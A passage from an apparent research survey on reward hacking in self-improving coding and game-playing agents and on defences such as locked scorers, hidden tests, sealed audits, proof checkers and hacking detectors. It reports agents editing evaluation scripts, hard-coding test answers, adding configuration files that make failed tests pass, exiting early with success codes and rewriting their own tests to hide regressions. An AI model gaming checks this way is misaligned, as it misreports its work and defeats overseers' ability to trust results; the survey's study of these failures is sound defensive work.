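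ANCHOR adds a separate supervisor model that reviews the training and puts a summary of its criticisms into the prompt for later steps. With it, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.2%. Three of the six models ended above their starting rates, and the other three remained below.

A fixed prompt based on the agent's own safety rules, without the supervisor, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate only to 43.9%, so continuing feedback seems to help. But the supervisor had an advantage on this test, because its instructions list excessive compensation of customers as a form of reward hacking and mention a refund in an example. The experiment therefore does not show whether a supervisor would notice a shortcut that its instructions did not describe.

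An agent can also carry cheating forward through its memory. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played runs of ten Wordle games, with memory carried over between games and the solution hidden where they could find it. Three models cheated, often only after several games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. One likely reason is that it remembered where to find the solution.

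### Cheats in a shared archive

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other's work. In Vaid's experiments, correct code always failed one faulty test, but the instructions prohibited special-casing the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with only 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Nearly all agents copied it when it was labeled as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, and most agents still copied the cheat when it was labeled as rejected. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows agents a way to pass the visible tests.

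This is a problem for loops that let new versions read an archive. An archive like the DGM's, which keeps low-scoring agents, could also keep rejected cheats, and later versions could learn from them. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but the experiments did not test this.

The risk depends on what a new version receives from earlier ones. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Short notes may therefore spread less cheating than full code. A child in the DGM starts as a copy of its parent's code, so it inherits any cheat in that code without having to imitate it.

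The 94% figure is not a reliable forecast for self-improving agents. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An agent in an ordinary loop can usually raise its score by honest work, which was impossible in these experiments.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that agents could pass honestly. They trained small models with reinforcement learning until the models learned to cheat a weak test program. One cheat added a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. Another ended the program early with a code that signals success. The researchers then gave other models these submissions as reference code for new tasks.

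When given ten references that used the configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When the references used the early exit instead, the rates were 18.6% and zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that the file spreads more easily because it resembles ordinary test infrastructure, while a bare exit command looks unrelated to the task.

The researchers also built chains in which each agent saw only passing submissions from the agent before it. Across all tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats. On hard tasks, which the model solved at most half the time without references, cheating persisted in several chains long after the original cheater had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the early exit became more common from one agent to the next, and the code comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

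Hu and colleagues derive a condition for this growth. Let x_t be the share of cheats among the passing submissions at step t, and suppose each agent sees k of these submissions, chosen at random. While cheats are rare, the chance that an agent sees one is about kx_t. Let θ₁ be the probability that it then cheats successfully, and u₀ the probability that it passes honestly when it sees no cheat. The share of cheats at the next step is then about

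x_(t+1) = R·x_t, where R = kθ₁ / u₀.

R is the factor by which the share of cheats changes at each step while that share is small. Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five submissions and, if one of them is a cheat, has a 10% chance of copying it. If agents pass honestly 80% of the time, R is 0.63 and cheating dies out. If they pass honestly 25% of the time, R is 2, so the share of cheats initially doubles at each step.

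The formula assumes that every passing submission is equally likely to serve as a reference. But a self-improvement loop may favour high-scoring submissions, and a cheat often has a perfect score. If agents were twice as likely to see a given cheat as a given honest submission, R would double. In the example with 80% honest success, it would rise from 0.63 to 1.25, enough for the cheat to spread. The risk is therefore greatest when honest progress has stalled and the loop keeps showing agents the top-scoring submissions.

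In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, a model combined the work of one cheating agent and three honest ones into a final submission. The submission almost never contained a cheat if an honest candidate had also passed the tests, but it sometimes did if none had.

The two studies differ on which models copy cheats most readily. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats readily, and GPT-5.5 almost never copied them at the first attempt. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The studies used different models and cheats, so neither supports a general ranking of developers. GPT-5.5 cheated more when it received feedback. It went on to cheat on 14.5% to 24.9% of the tasks it had failed at first, depending on how many references had the configuration file.

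### DarwinX, where cheating became rarer

A loop can also pass on habits that make cheating less common. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that improves the harness of Monet, an agent built by Salesforce, without changing the language model. The system compares each child with its parent task by task, and keeps the child only if it gains more than it loses overall and its total losses stay within a set limit. The system then tests the child again before allowing it to become a parent.

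In one experiment, Monet worked in web applications for tasks such as email, invoicing and medical records. It controlled the browser by writing JavaScript, which also let it bypass the applications. For example, valid ways to add a tag to a patient's record included clicking the right buttons and calling the application's own function for adding tags. Writing the tag directly into the stored data was invalid, as was reading the server's files to learn how the application worked.

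Zhang and colleagues audited the agent's actions on 1,260 test tasks before and after evolution. The number of tasks it passed by invalid means fell from 120 to 17, while the share it passed by valid means rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. The total number of invalid runs, including failed attempts, fell from 293 to 17. The original agent had often used the benchmark's scoring interface or information from the host computer. The evolved agent did neither, and all 17 of its invalid runs involved writing directly to stored data, which the original agent had done in 15 runs.

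The system does not appear to have used the audit to select versions. It selected them by how an LLM judge scored their results on 300 synthetic tasks. The audit combined a code-analysis program with a second LLM judge, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a check on completed runs. However, they write in an appendix that compliance was "scored jointly with capability", which leaves some doubt about whether the audit affected selection. The judge used for selection may also have penalised visible shortcuts.

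The original agent already had simple filters that blocked some known shortcuts, so they alone cannot explain the fall. They may still have contributed by making the agent more likely to learn valid methods in place of the blocked shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have separated the effects of the filters from those of the evolved edits.

A plausible cause is that the edits made honest work more likely to succeed, which reduced the need for shortcuts. The original prompt told the agent to use only the visible interface, so it had no permitted alternative when it got stuck. The evolved prompt allowed it to call the application's own functions if the interface offered no way to do the task. It also told the agent to write down what a finished task should look like before starting, and to reload the page to confirm that the change had been saved.

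The synthetic tasks may also have helped, because they had no automatic checker for an agent to find and read. The private grade in AIDE² may have reduced hacking in its lineage in a similar way.

A score can be inaccurate even when there is little cheating. In another DarwinX experiment, on command-line tasks, the score on the tasks used for selection rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 tasks not used for selection, the evolved agent solved 28 and the original agent solved 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

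The DarwinX audit checked what agents did while working on tasks, whereas the audit by Wang and colleagues checked the edits that agents made to their harnesses. An evolved agent could behave well on every task and still carry an edit that leaves failed runs out of its records. Checks of the agent's behaviour would miss such an edit, but locking the scoring and recording code could prevent it.

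## Verification and outcome checks that the agent cannot change

Locking a check stops an agent from altering it, but the agent may still be able to read it or may have written it. Each possibility gives the agent a different way to hack its score, so each needs its own protection.

| Protection | Hacking it blocks | Hacking it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot alter the check | Editing the scorer or the tests, overwriting a saved score | Hard-coding answers to tests it can read |
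| The agent cannot read the check | Hard-coding answers, fitting code to the test inputs | Replacing the check or its result |
| The agent did not write the check | Easy tests, tests that share the agent's own mistakes | Any hacking that requires only reading or altering the check |

In the checkout example, locking the test file would not help, because the agent could still read the three tests and pass them with a lookup table. Hiding the tests would prevent the lookup table, but it would not stop the agent from overwriting the saved score. If the agent had written the tests, it could have left out the member with a coupon, deliberately or by oversight.

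The agent must also be unable to change the check's inputs, such as the log that agent 114 changed in the DGM's experiment on invented tool calls.

### Locking the scorer

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked agents to improve machine-learning programs for credit risk, image recognition and sentiment analysis. Each agent worked in a folder that also held the evaluation script and the test data. The researchers compared four arrangements: no protection, a locked scorer, no access to test data during training, and both protections together. They locked the scorer by calculating the score with a clean copy stored outside the folder.

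A scripted attacker tried to edit the scorer and to train on the test data. Without protection, both attacks worked in every run. Locking the scorer stopped only the edits, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the training on it. With both protections, neither attack succeeded in 240 runs.

The researchers then asked ordinary agents to improve the score, without telling them to edit the scorer or use the test data. The agents edited the evaluation script in half of their runs, and the researchers saw none of them read the test data during training. With the scorer locked, these edits necessarily had no effect on the score, because the scoring system did not use the edited script. The median running time was about 25 to 31% longer with this protection. In control runs where the agent made no edits, full protection added only about 2%.

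The 50% rate is a poor guide to current agents. The models were TinyLlama and a small, old Qwen model, and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, even if the model could not identify the script's purpose. Two agent designs ran the same number of episodes, so a rate of exactly 50% could also mean that one design edited the script in every episode and the other in none.

### Hiding the tests

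*ImpossibleBench* (2025), the benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, compared read-only tests with hidden ones. Making the tests read-only worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them. It did not stop agents from writing special cases for the tests or redefining the equality operator so that wrong answers counted as correct. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the original benchmark, where the tests are sound. One likely reason is that honest agents use tests to find out what the task requires.

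A readable scorer can therefore help an agent do better work as well as cheat. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects. They had three systems evolve programs for filtering noisy signals, with and without access to the scorer's code, and tested the programs on signals that were not in the scorer. The table gives averages over the three systems.

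| Test signals | Scorer hidden | Scorer readable | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the scorer | 0.702 | 0.795 | 0.093 |
| New signals of the same kinds | 0.698 | 0.750 | 0.052 |
| New kinds of signal and noise | 0.704 | 0.712 | 0.009 |

More than half of the gain carried over to new signals of the same kinds, but almost none carried over to new kinds. On the new kinds, one system kept a gain of 0.066, while the other two each lost 0.020. Each setting had only three runs per system, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

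On a circle-packing problem, access to the scorer changed the result by less than 1%. The scorer measures exactly what the designers want, so the agent has no narrower target to overfit. Hiding the tests matters most when they cover only a sample of a broader goal.

### When the agent writes its own tests

Designers often let a self-improving agent write its own tests, because nobody has time to write a new specification after every edit. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to these tests over ten rounds of self-improvement. The agent had to write a program that plays an Atari video game. In each round, it could edit both the program and the tests, and it saw the test results.

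The researchers also had each program play 30 complete games under conditions that the agent never saw. They call the difference between the agent's own test results and the results in these hidden games the verifier-deployment gap. The gap appears when the agent's tests indicate success but the hidden score is low, falling or not recovering.

Seven models each tried five games. In all 35 combinations, the final self-score was at least 0.70 out of 1, but in 15 of them the program did worse than random play. In Pong, six models ended with the lowest possible score, −21, but had self-scores of at least 0.83.

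Some agents never found a useful strategy, but their tests still passed. Others found one but later edited it out and changed their tests to fit the new program. In one run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the game Breakout, the hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The agent's tests had a near-perfect pass rate throughout, so they did not reveal either drop.

Careless testing explains only part of the gap. In the hidden games, the controls sometimes repeated the previous move instead of making the new one. The agents could not observe this, so even an honest and careful tester could have missed it. A self-score of 1.00 may also mean very little, since an agent can pass a test that only requires the paddle to move.

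Guo and colleagues give a lower bound on the errors of any acceptance gate that relies only on what the agent can see:

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

Here α is the chance that the gate rejects a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β is the chance that it accepts one that is worse. P₊ and P₋ are the probability distributions of the evidence when the candidate is no worse and when it is worse, respectively. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions.

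Suppose 95% of sound candidates and 85% of harmful ones pass the agent's tests, and the gate's only input is whether a candidate passed. The distance is then 0.10, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.90. A gate that accepts exactly the candidates that pass reaches this limit, with 5% false rejections and 85% false acceptances. A stricter gate would make fewer false acceptances, but only by rejecting more sound candidates.

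Whatever evidence the gate accepts, its chance of rejecting a sound candidate plus its chance of accepting a harmful one equals 1 minus the difference between the chances that a sound and a harmful candidate produce that evidence. That difference cannot exceed the total variation distance between the evidence from sound and harmful candidates, so the two errors add up to at least 1 minus that distance. This bound applies to outside evidence as well as to an agent's own tests, and it does not show that an agent's own tests are always useless. Outside evidence helps only if it looks different for sound and harmful candidates.

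### A sealed audit

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but they no longer determine which version is kept. Instead, a fixed program outside the agent's control tests both the current version and the candidate on a set of hidden games. These games are separate from those the researchers use for the final evaluation.

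If b is the incumbent's audit score and c is the candidate's, SEAL accepts the candidate when

c ≥ b − δ, where δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

The slack δ keeps the gate from rejecting a candidate over a small drop in score that may be random. It is a fixed share ρ of the incumbent's score, with a minimum of δ_min. With ρ = 0.1, δ_min = 1 and an incumbent score of 14, the slack is 1.4, so a candidate needs at least 12.6.

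The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted its candidate. It does not see the games, the scores or the slack, so it has no number to optimise. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests, which removes any tests adapted to a harmful version's faults.

Because the rule compares each candidate only with the latest incumbent, the losses that the slack allows can add up without limit. With a slack of 10%, ten successive candidates that each lose the full allowance would leave the agent with 35% of its original score. Comparing each candidate with the best earlier version as well would prevent this.

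The most complete results are for Breakout, in which random play scores 1.7 and a human reference player scores 30.5. The table shows the average hidden score over three runs and half the difference between the best and worst scores.

| Model | No protection | Agent's tests decide, with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
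| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL raised the average score for all six models. GPT-5.5's average rose from 7.4 to 15.2, but its self-score was 1.00 in both cases, so the agent's own tests could not distinguish the two results. Two milder rules did not help reliably. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and the other required a candidate to beat a trivial program. Under each rule, four of the six models scored lower than they did with no protection.

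Many of these differences are uncertain because each cell has only three runs. Doubao's average of 35.1, for example, has a half-range of 26.0. Revealing the audit scores seems to have hurt Doubao and GPT-5.5, made no difference to DeepSeek and changed Gemini's average by only 2 points. Secrecy may matter a great deal for some models, but we cannot tell which from these runs.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires an outside audit. The conditions in the table did not all give the agent the same number of attempts, so Guo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with equal numbers for four models. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the system could roll back versions rejected by the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Rollback without any hidden games therefore gave about four fifths of the gain, and the audit added the rest. This was a pilot,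 and it conflicts with the main results, in which GPT-5.5 gained nothing from rollback based on its own tests.

On three other games, SEAL did better than no protection in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. The gains ranged from negligible to large. GPT-5.5's score rose from −21 to −6 on Pong, but only from 779 to 801 on Ms. Pac-Man.

The agent cannot rewrite a sealed audit, but the audit is still a proxy, and a small set of games can rank two versions in the wrong order. In a longer DeepSeek run on Breakout, SEAL accepted two early versions and rejected all 19 later candidates. The second accepted version raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8.

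### Testing drafts on real tasks

An agent can also use an outside check before it submits an edit. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied an optimiser, a model that rewrites the harness of another agent. The other agent had to fix reported problems in Python projects. Some versions of the optimiser could also rewrite their own prompts, tools and notes.

In the first experiment, some optimisers could run the agent with a draft edit on one training task and see whether the project's tests passed. The others could only read logs of earlier runs. The system chose the harness that did best on 50 validation tasks and then measured it on 108 newer ones.

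| Optimiser | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 34.0% |
| Cannot test drafts or rewrite itself | 39.2% |
| Can rewrite itself, cannot test drafts | 31.8% |
| Can test drafts, cannot rewrite itself | 39.8% |
| Can do both | 41.1% |

The 31.8% is a second measurement of the starting harness, which the system kept because none of that optimiser's edits beat it on the validation tasks. It therefore does not show that self-rewriting made the agent worse. The two results for the same harness differ by 2.2 points, more than the difference between 39.2% and 41.1%, and each row comes from only one run of the loop. The experiment suggests that untested lessons can make self-rewriting useless, but it does not establish that doing both is best.

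Wang and colleagues explain the result with a theorem similar to the bound on acceptance gates. Suppose a failure has two possible causes that need different repairs, and the existing logs look similar under both. Rereading the logs cannot reduce the chance of a wrong repair below a certain minimum, but running a new check can if its result depends on the cause. In a related test, a model that read logs of failed runs located the planted fault, or a step next to it, only 57.3% of the time.

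The full VERSE system adds tools for replaying a failure and for changing a single step to see whether the failure disappears. The optimiser can build on these tools but cannot change them or the rules for selecting a harness. It learns which validation tasks its edits fixed or broke, but never sees the content of those tasks.

Adding VERSE with self-rewriting improved all four existing optimisers. On the Python test, the best result with VERSE was 42.3%, against 39.2% for the strongest optimiser without it. On newer tasks in five programming languages, the figures were 37.7% and 29.3%. VERSE was ahead in all 16 comparisons in the main results, but these come from only four runs with the system and four without it.

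In the logs, only 17 of 170 draft tests found that the draft had fixed a failing task it was meant to fix. The other drafts might have looked convincing without a test. Over 18 runs, the optimisers' submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, so counting only the fixes would have greatly overestimated progress.

Optimisers that could rewrite themselves learned to check whether a draft broke tasks the agent already solved. They included such a task in 34 of 81 draft tests, compared with 2 of 89 for the fixed optimisers. When a draft fixed none of its targets, they revised it before submission 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the fixed optimisers. But their drafts were not noticeably more likely to work. In one comparison without self-rewriting, removing the draft tests lowered the final result only from 38.0% to 37.7%. Testing drafts on real tasks seems to help when the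 optimiser chooses informative tests and acts on the results.

### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every input, including those that tests leave out. A proof that the checkout function returns the right price for every item and customer would rule out both the lookup table and the missing combination of discounts. A program such as Lean can check each step of the proof.

A proof checker needs less secrecy than a test. The agent can read the theorem, run the checker repeatedly and study its error messages, because none of this helps it pass without a valid proof. The designers only have to prevent the agent from altering the checker or replacing the theorem.

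*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the self-improving agent design of *Hyperagents* to mathematical proofs. The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools, proof search method and the procedure by which it improves itself. A fixed program around the agent, called the trusted runtime, determines which problems count as solved.

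The runtime ignores the agent's own report of success. It combines the original theorem with the agent's proof and checks them again in Lean. Several rules close off other ways to cheat:

- The proof cannot contain commands that would introduce a different theorem.
- It cannot use "sorry" or "admit", which tell Lean to accept a step without proof.
- The runtime rejects or reverses any change to its own files.
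- The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of its folder.

After 15 generations, the share of 244 hidden problems solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. The improvement was uneven, and one agent from generation 9 solved only 11.9%. The best agents wrote a complete proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again, often using new tools to check that the theorems they wanted to cite existed. The practice problems grew harder as the agent improved. In a run where the practice problems stayed fixed, the best agent reached 32.0%.

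The researchers ran each version of the loop only once, so the gap between 45.1% and 32.0% may not recur. They also tested nine agents from the first run on the hidden problems and only two from the second, which gave the first run more chances at a high score. The rise from 12.7% is too large for luck to explain. Even 45.1% is well below the 99.2% that a human-designed system reached with a different language model.

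Proof checking does not show whether the agent proved the right statement. *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls a valid formal statement with the wrong meaning a "semantic hallucination". Common causes include a wrong definition, a missing or added assumption, and a change in what the theorem is about.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives an example of an error that is easy to miss. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone uses these numbers for prices and asks for a proof that a $5 coupon never makes a price negative. The proof is trivial and Lean will accept it, but the example's Python checkout function returns −2 for a $3 item.

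Mistakes of this kind occur in established benchmarks. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined the collection from which Li and colleagues drew their hidden problems. It found 16 problems in the test and validation sets that were unprovable as written, and others that the translation into Lean had made too easy. The unprovable problems lower every agent's score, and the simplified ones let agents score higher without showing the intended skill.

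A language model may not notice a faulty statement. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the mathematics of machine learning, three wrong statements survived several rounds of review by the AI that was writing the proofs. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger changes to its approach, until a person found counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and check it again if proof attempts keep failing. Repeated failure can reveal that a statement is false or too hard, but it won't expose one that is true but too weak, like the one about the coupon, because the agent proves it quickly.

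Designers can also use proofs to protect the harness itself. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness written in Lean in which agents can add new tools but cannot give themselves new permissions. Under its separation-of-duties rule, whoever proposes an action may not also authorise it. For example, an agent can edit a build file, but only a person can approve the file. The approval applies to the exact bytes that the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

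These proofs also have limits, which Eisenach and colleagues list beside each theorem. One theorem shows that an agent's file tools cannot name a path outside its permitted folders. But it covers only the text of the path, so the system must check for links to other folders while it runs. Another shows that a new tool uses only approved building blocks, but it assumes those blocks are safe.

### How hidden tests wear out

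Each use of a hidden test leaks a little information about it. If a gate rejects one edit and accepts another, the agent can use that decision in its next proposal. After many rounds, the candidates can fit the hidden cases even though the agent has never seen them. Fresh cases would avoid this, but they are expensive.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a deliberately severe case in which a question-answering agent used the same 20 examples to plan and select its edits. Its average gain on those examples reached 24.4 points, but on 100 other questions its gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round and became a loss of 2.2 points by the tenth. The 20 examples were visible to the improvement loop, so a hidden set should become unreliable more slowly.

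How slowly a hidden test set becomes unreliable depends on how much the loop learns from each use. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) showed that reused hidden data can remain reliable if a short description captures everything the analyst has learned from it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to self-improving agents. In its system, REUSE, the agent learns only which candidate was accepted, if any. The hidden set can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of these decisions, and the possible sequences can be counted.

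With K candidates per round and p acceptances in the first t − 1 rounds, the number of possible sequences is

C(t − 1, p) × K^p,

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds with an acceptance. REUSE divides a total error allowance among all these possibilities, so each new decision requires stronger evidence. If there are eight candidates per round, the total allowance is 5% and half of it goes to the acceptance test, a candidate in round 1 must solve at least 11 hidden tasks that the incumbent fails, even if it loses none. In round 10, after two acceptances, it must solve 30. On a benchmark of 50 tasks of which the incumbent solves half, no candidate could pass.

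Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a much larger hidden set. Over 200 rounds, a language model edited a program that classified forest land, and the loop used 2,000 examples to select versions. A simple rule that accepted the top-scoring version whenever it beat the current one made 75 false acceptances in 30 runs, about 19% of its acceptances, while REUSE made none. Both improved the program's accuracy by 7.0 points, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm. A simpler correction, which divided the allowance equally among all possible comparisons, also avoided false acceptances but improved accuracy by only 2.4 points.

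Other evidence suggests that large hidden sets lose reliability slowly with repeated use. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents built on Claude Opus develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds. When the agents saw only a score, their results on the validation data stayed close to those on untouched data. One bit of feedback, indicating whether a model was the best so far, worked as well as the full score.

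The same agents overfitted when they could read the validation data and the researchers told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Bertran and colleagues detected this by giving a short description of the method to a new agent that had no access to the validation data. The new agent failed to reproduce the result at each of these 38 checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64.

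These validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, far more than most agent benchmarks. With 5,000 examples and a budget of 50 attempts, the general guarantee for one-bit feedback allows an error of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 50 examples and the same budget, those errors grow to 24 and 47 points, too large for the guarantee to be useful.

Working systems often have even fewer hidden cases. Wahi reports that most of the team's test sets left only four to eight hidden cases, so one case could move the score by 12 to 25 points. For sets of fewer than 20 cases, the team used no hidden cases. On its largest set, one round of changes raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The hidden gain amounts to only two cases, though Wahi regards the result as good evidence that the improvement was general.

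It is hard to say how much of a loop's reliability comes from hidden selection cases. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* argues that strict selection on such cases matters more than a sophisticated optimiser, but in its own experiment, removing them lowered the test score by less than one point.

### Goals that hidden tests miss

A fresh, secret and locked test can still fail to measure what users want. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of software projects judged patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark, and would have rejected about half. The patches came from agents of 2024 and 2025, which could not revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would. The result is therefore clearer evidence of a weakness in the tests than of a limit on what agents can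 do.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change. Such tests can fail another correct solution to the same problem. *SpecBench* partly avoids this by checking only behaviour that its specification requires, but someone first has to write a complete specification.

For many goals, nobody can write a checker like the one Li and colleagues use for mathematical proofs. They can keep theirs fixed because mathematics has a fixed standard for a valid proof, but no comparable standard exists for a clear explanation or a useful contract review. Designers can still lock an LLM judge and hide its instructions, which would stop an agent from replacing the scoring guide with a placeholder. But if the judge scores polished work above correct work, the loop will keep selecting for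 polish.

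## Cost and repetition as evidence

A locked and hidden test can show that a new version of an agent solves more tasks, but not why. The agent may have become more skilled, it may make ten attempts at each task and keep the one that passes, or it may have had a lucky run. The cost of the work and the results of repeated runs help distinguish these explanations.

### What cost adds to a success rate

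In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should report cost together with accuracy, because an agent can often raise its accuracy just by trying again. They compared three published coding agents with simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One baseline called the model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. This baseline's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best published agent, and one of the published agents cost more than 50 times as much as the baseline.

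The models in that comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old, but extra attempts can still pass for better design in a self-improvement loop. The DGM's rule for choosing parents ignores cost, so an edit that has the agent make several attempts and pick the best gets the same credit as one that improves every attempt.

*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses token consumption as a sign of whether an agent learns from experience. An agent that remembers how it solved a task should need fewer tokens for the next similar one. The paper uses the term "pseudo-evolution" for an agent that keeps completing tasks while its token use doesn't fall and its success rate doesn't rise.

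In the main experiment, each agent started with an empty memory. It did the same task three times, then did two variants with a detail changed, such as a file name or search term. The table shows the average number of tokens, in thousands, over 12 easy tasks.

| Agent | First run | Third run | First variant | Second variant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
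| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |
| Hermes | 356 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw had almost the same success rate, but OpenClaw used nearly ten times as many tokens on the first run and 17.6 times as many on the third. On one task the ratio was 31.2. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to OpenClaw resending long, uncompressed context.

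The paper treats GenericAgent's 68% fall in cost between the first and third runs as real learning, and OpenClaw's result as pseudo-evolution because its median change was close to zero. The means do not fit this verdict well. OpenClaw's mean cost fell by 41% between the first and third runs, and on the two variants it was 54% and 53% below the first run, compared with 52% and 30% for GenericAgent. Probably OpenClaw's costs fell sharply on a few high-cost tasks and did not change on most others. If so, whether its result counts as learning depends on whether one uses the mean or the median.

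Cost can also stay flat for reasons other than objective hacking. Codex's token use fell by only 10%, but it was the cheapest agent on the first run, so it had little left to save. It also ran on a different model from the other four. Claude Code and Codex store repeated parts of their prompts, which lowers the recorded cost without any learning. A 15-minute time limit on Claude Code, Codex and Hermes cut off their longest runs, which affected both their token counts and their success rates.

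Falling cost is misleading if the agent has only memorised an answer. Jiang and colleagues found cases of this in OpenClaw's runs. In another experiment, they placed three unrelated tasks between the first task and the last. OpenClaw's median cost fell by 13.1% when the last task was identical to the first, but rose by 22.2% when it was a variant. GenericAgent's median cost fell in both cases, by 35.2% on the identical task and 29.2% on the variant. A saving that carries over to variants is therefore better evidence of learning than one that appears only when the same task is repeated.

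### When the cheapest route is a hack

Even if low token use is evidence of learning, rewarding it can favor hacks, because a hack is often the way to pass a test with the fewest tokens. Suppose an agent can solve a task honestly with 60,000 tokens or copy a saved answer with 5,000. If the score depends only on passing, both score 1. If the designers deduct 0.01 for every 10,000 tokens, the honest solution scores 0.94 and the copied answer 0.995, so the loop will select the version that copies. A fixed budget, like the one in AIDE², avoids this problem because it limits how much an agent can use without rewarding it for using less.

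In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) treat low effort as a warning sign of hacking. They trained small Qwen models on mathematics and programming problems with planted weaknesses. In one case the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit the weaknesses while writing reasoning that looked normal.

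The detection method, TRACE, cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points and makes it answer immediately. If the model already earns a high reward after a small part of the reasoning, it probably did not need the rest. TRACE flags a response if the model reaches a high reward earlier in its reasoning than it typically did before training.

In one test on mathematics problems, TRACE achieved an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a larger model that read the full reasoning. F1 combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. On programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. A simple token count would have missed these hacks, because the models still wrote out long, plausible solutions.

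TRACE requires access to the model's reasoning and assumes that the original model does not hack. A model that has become much better without hacking might also reach the answer early, although in these experiments the score stayed low for a model trained without hacking.

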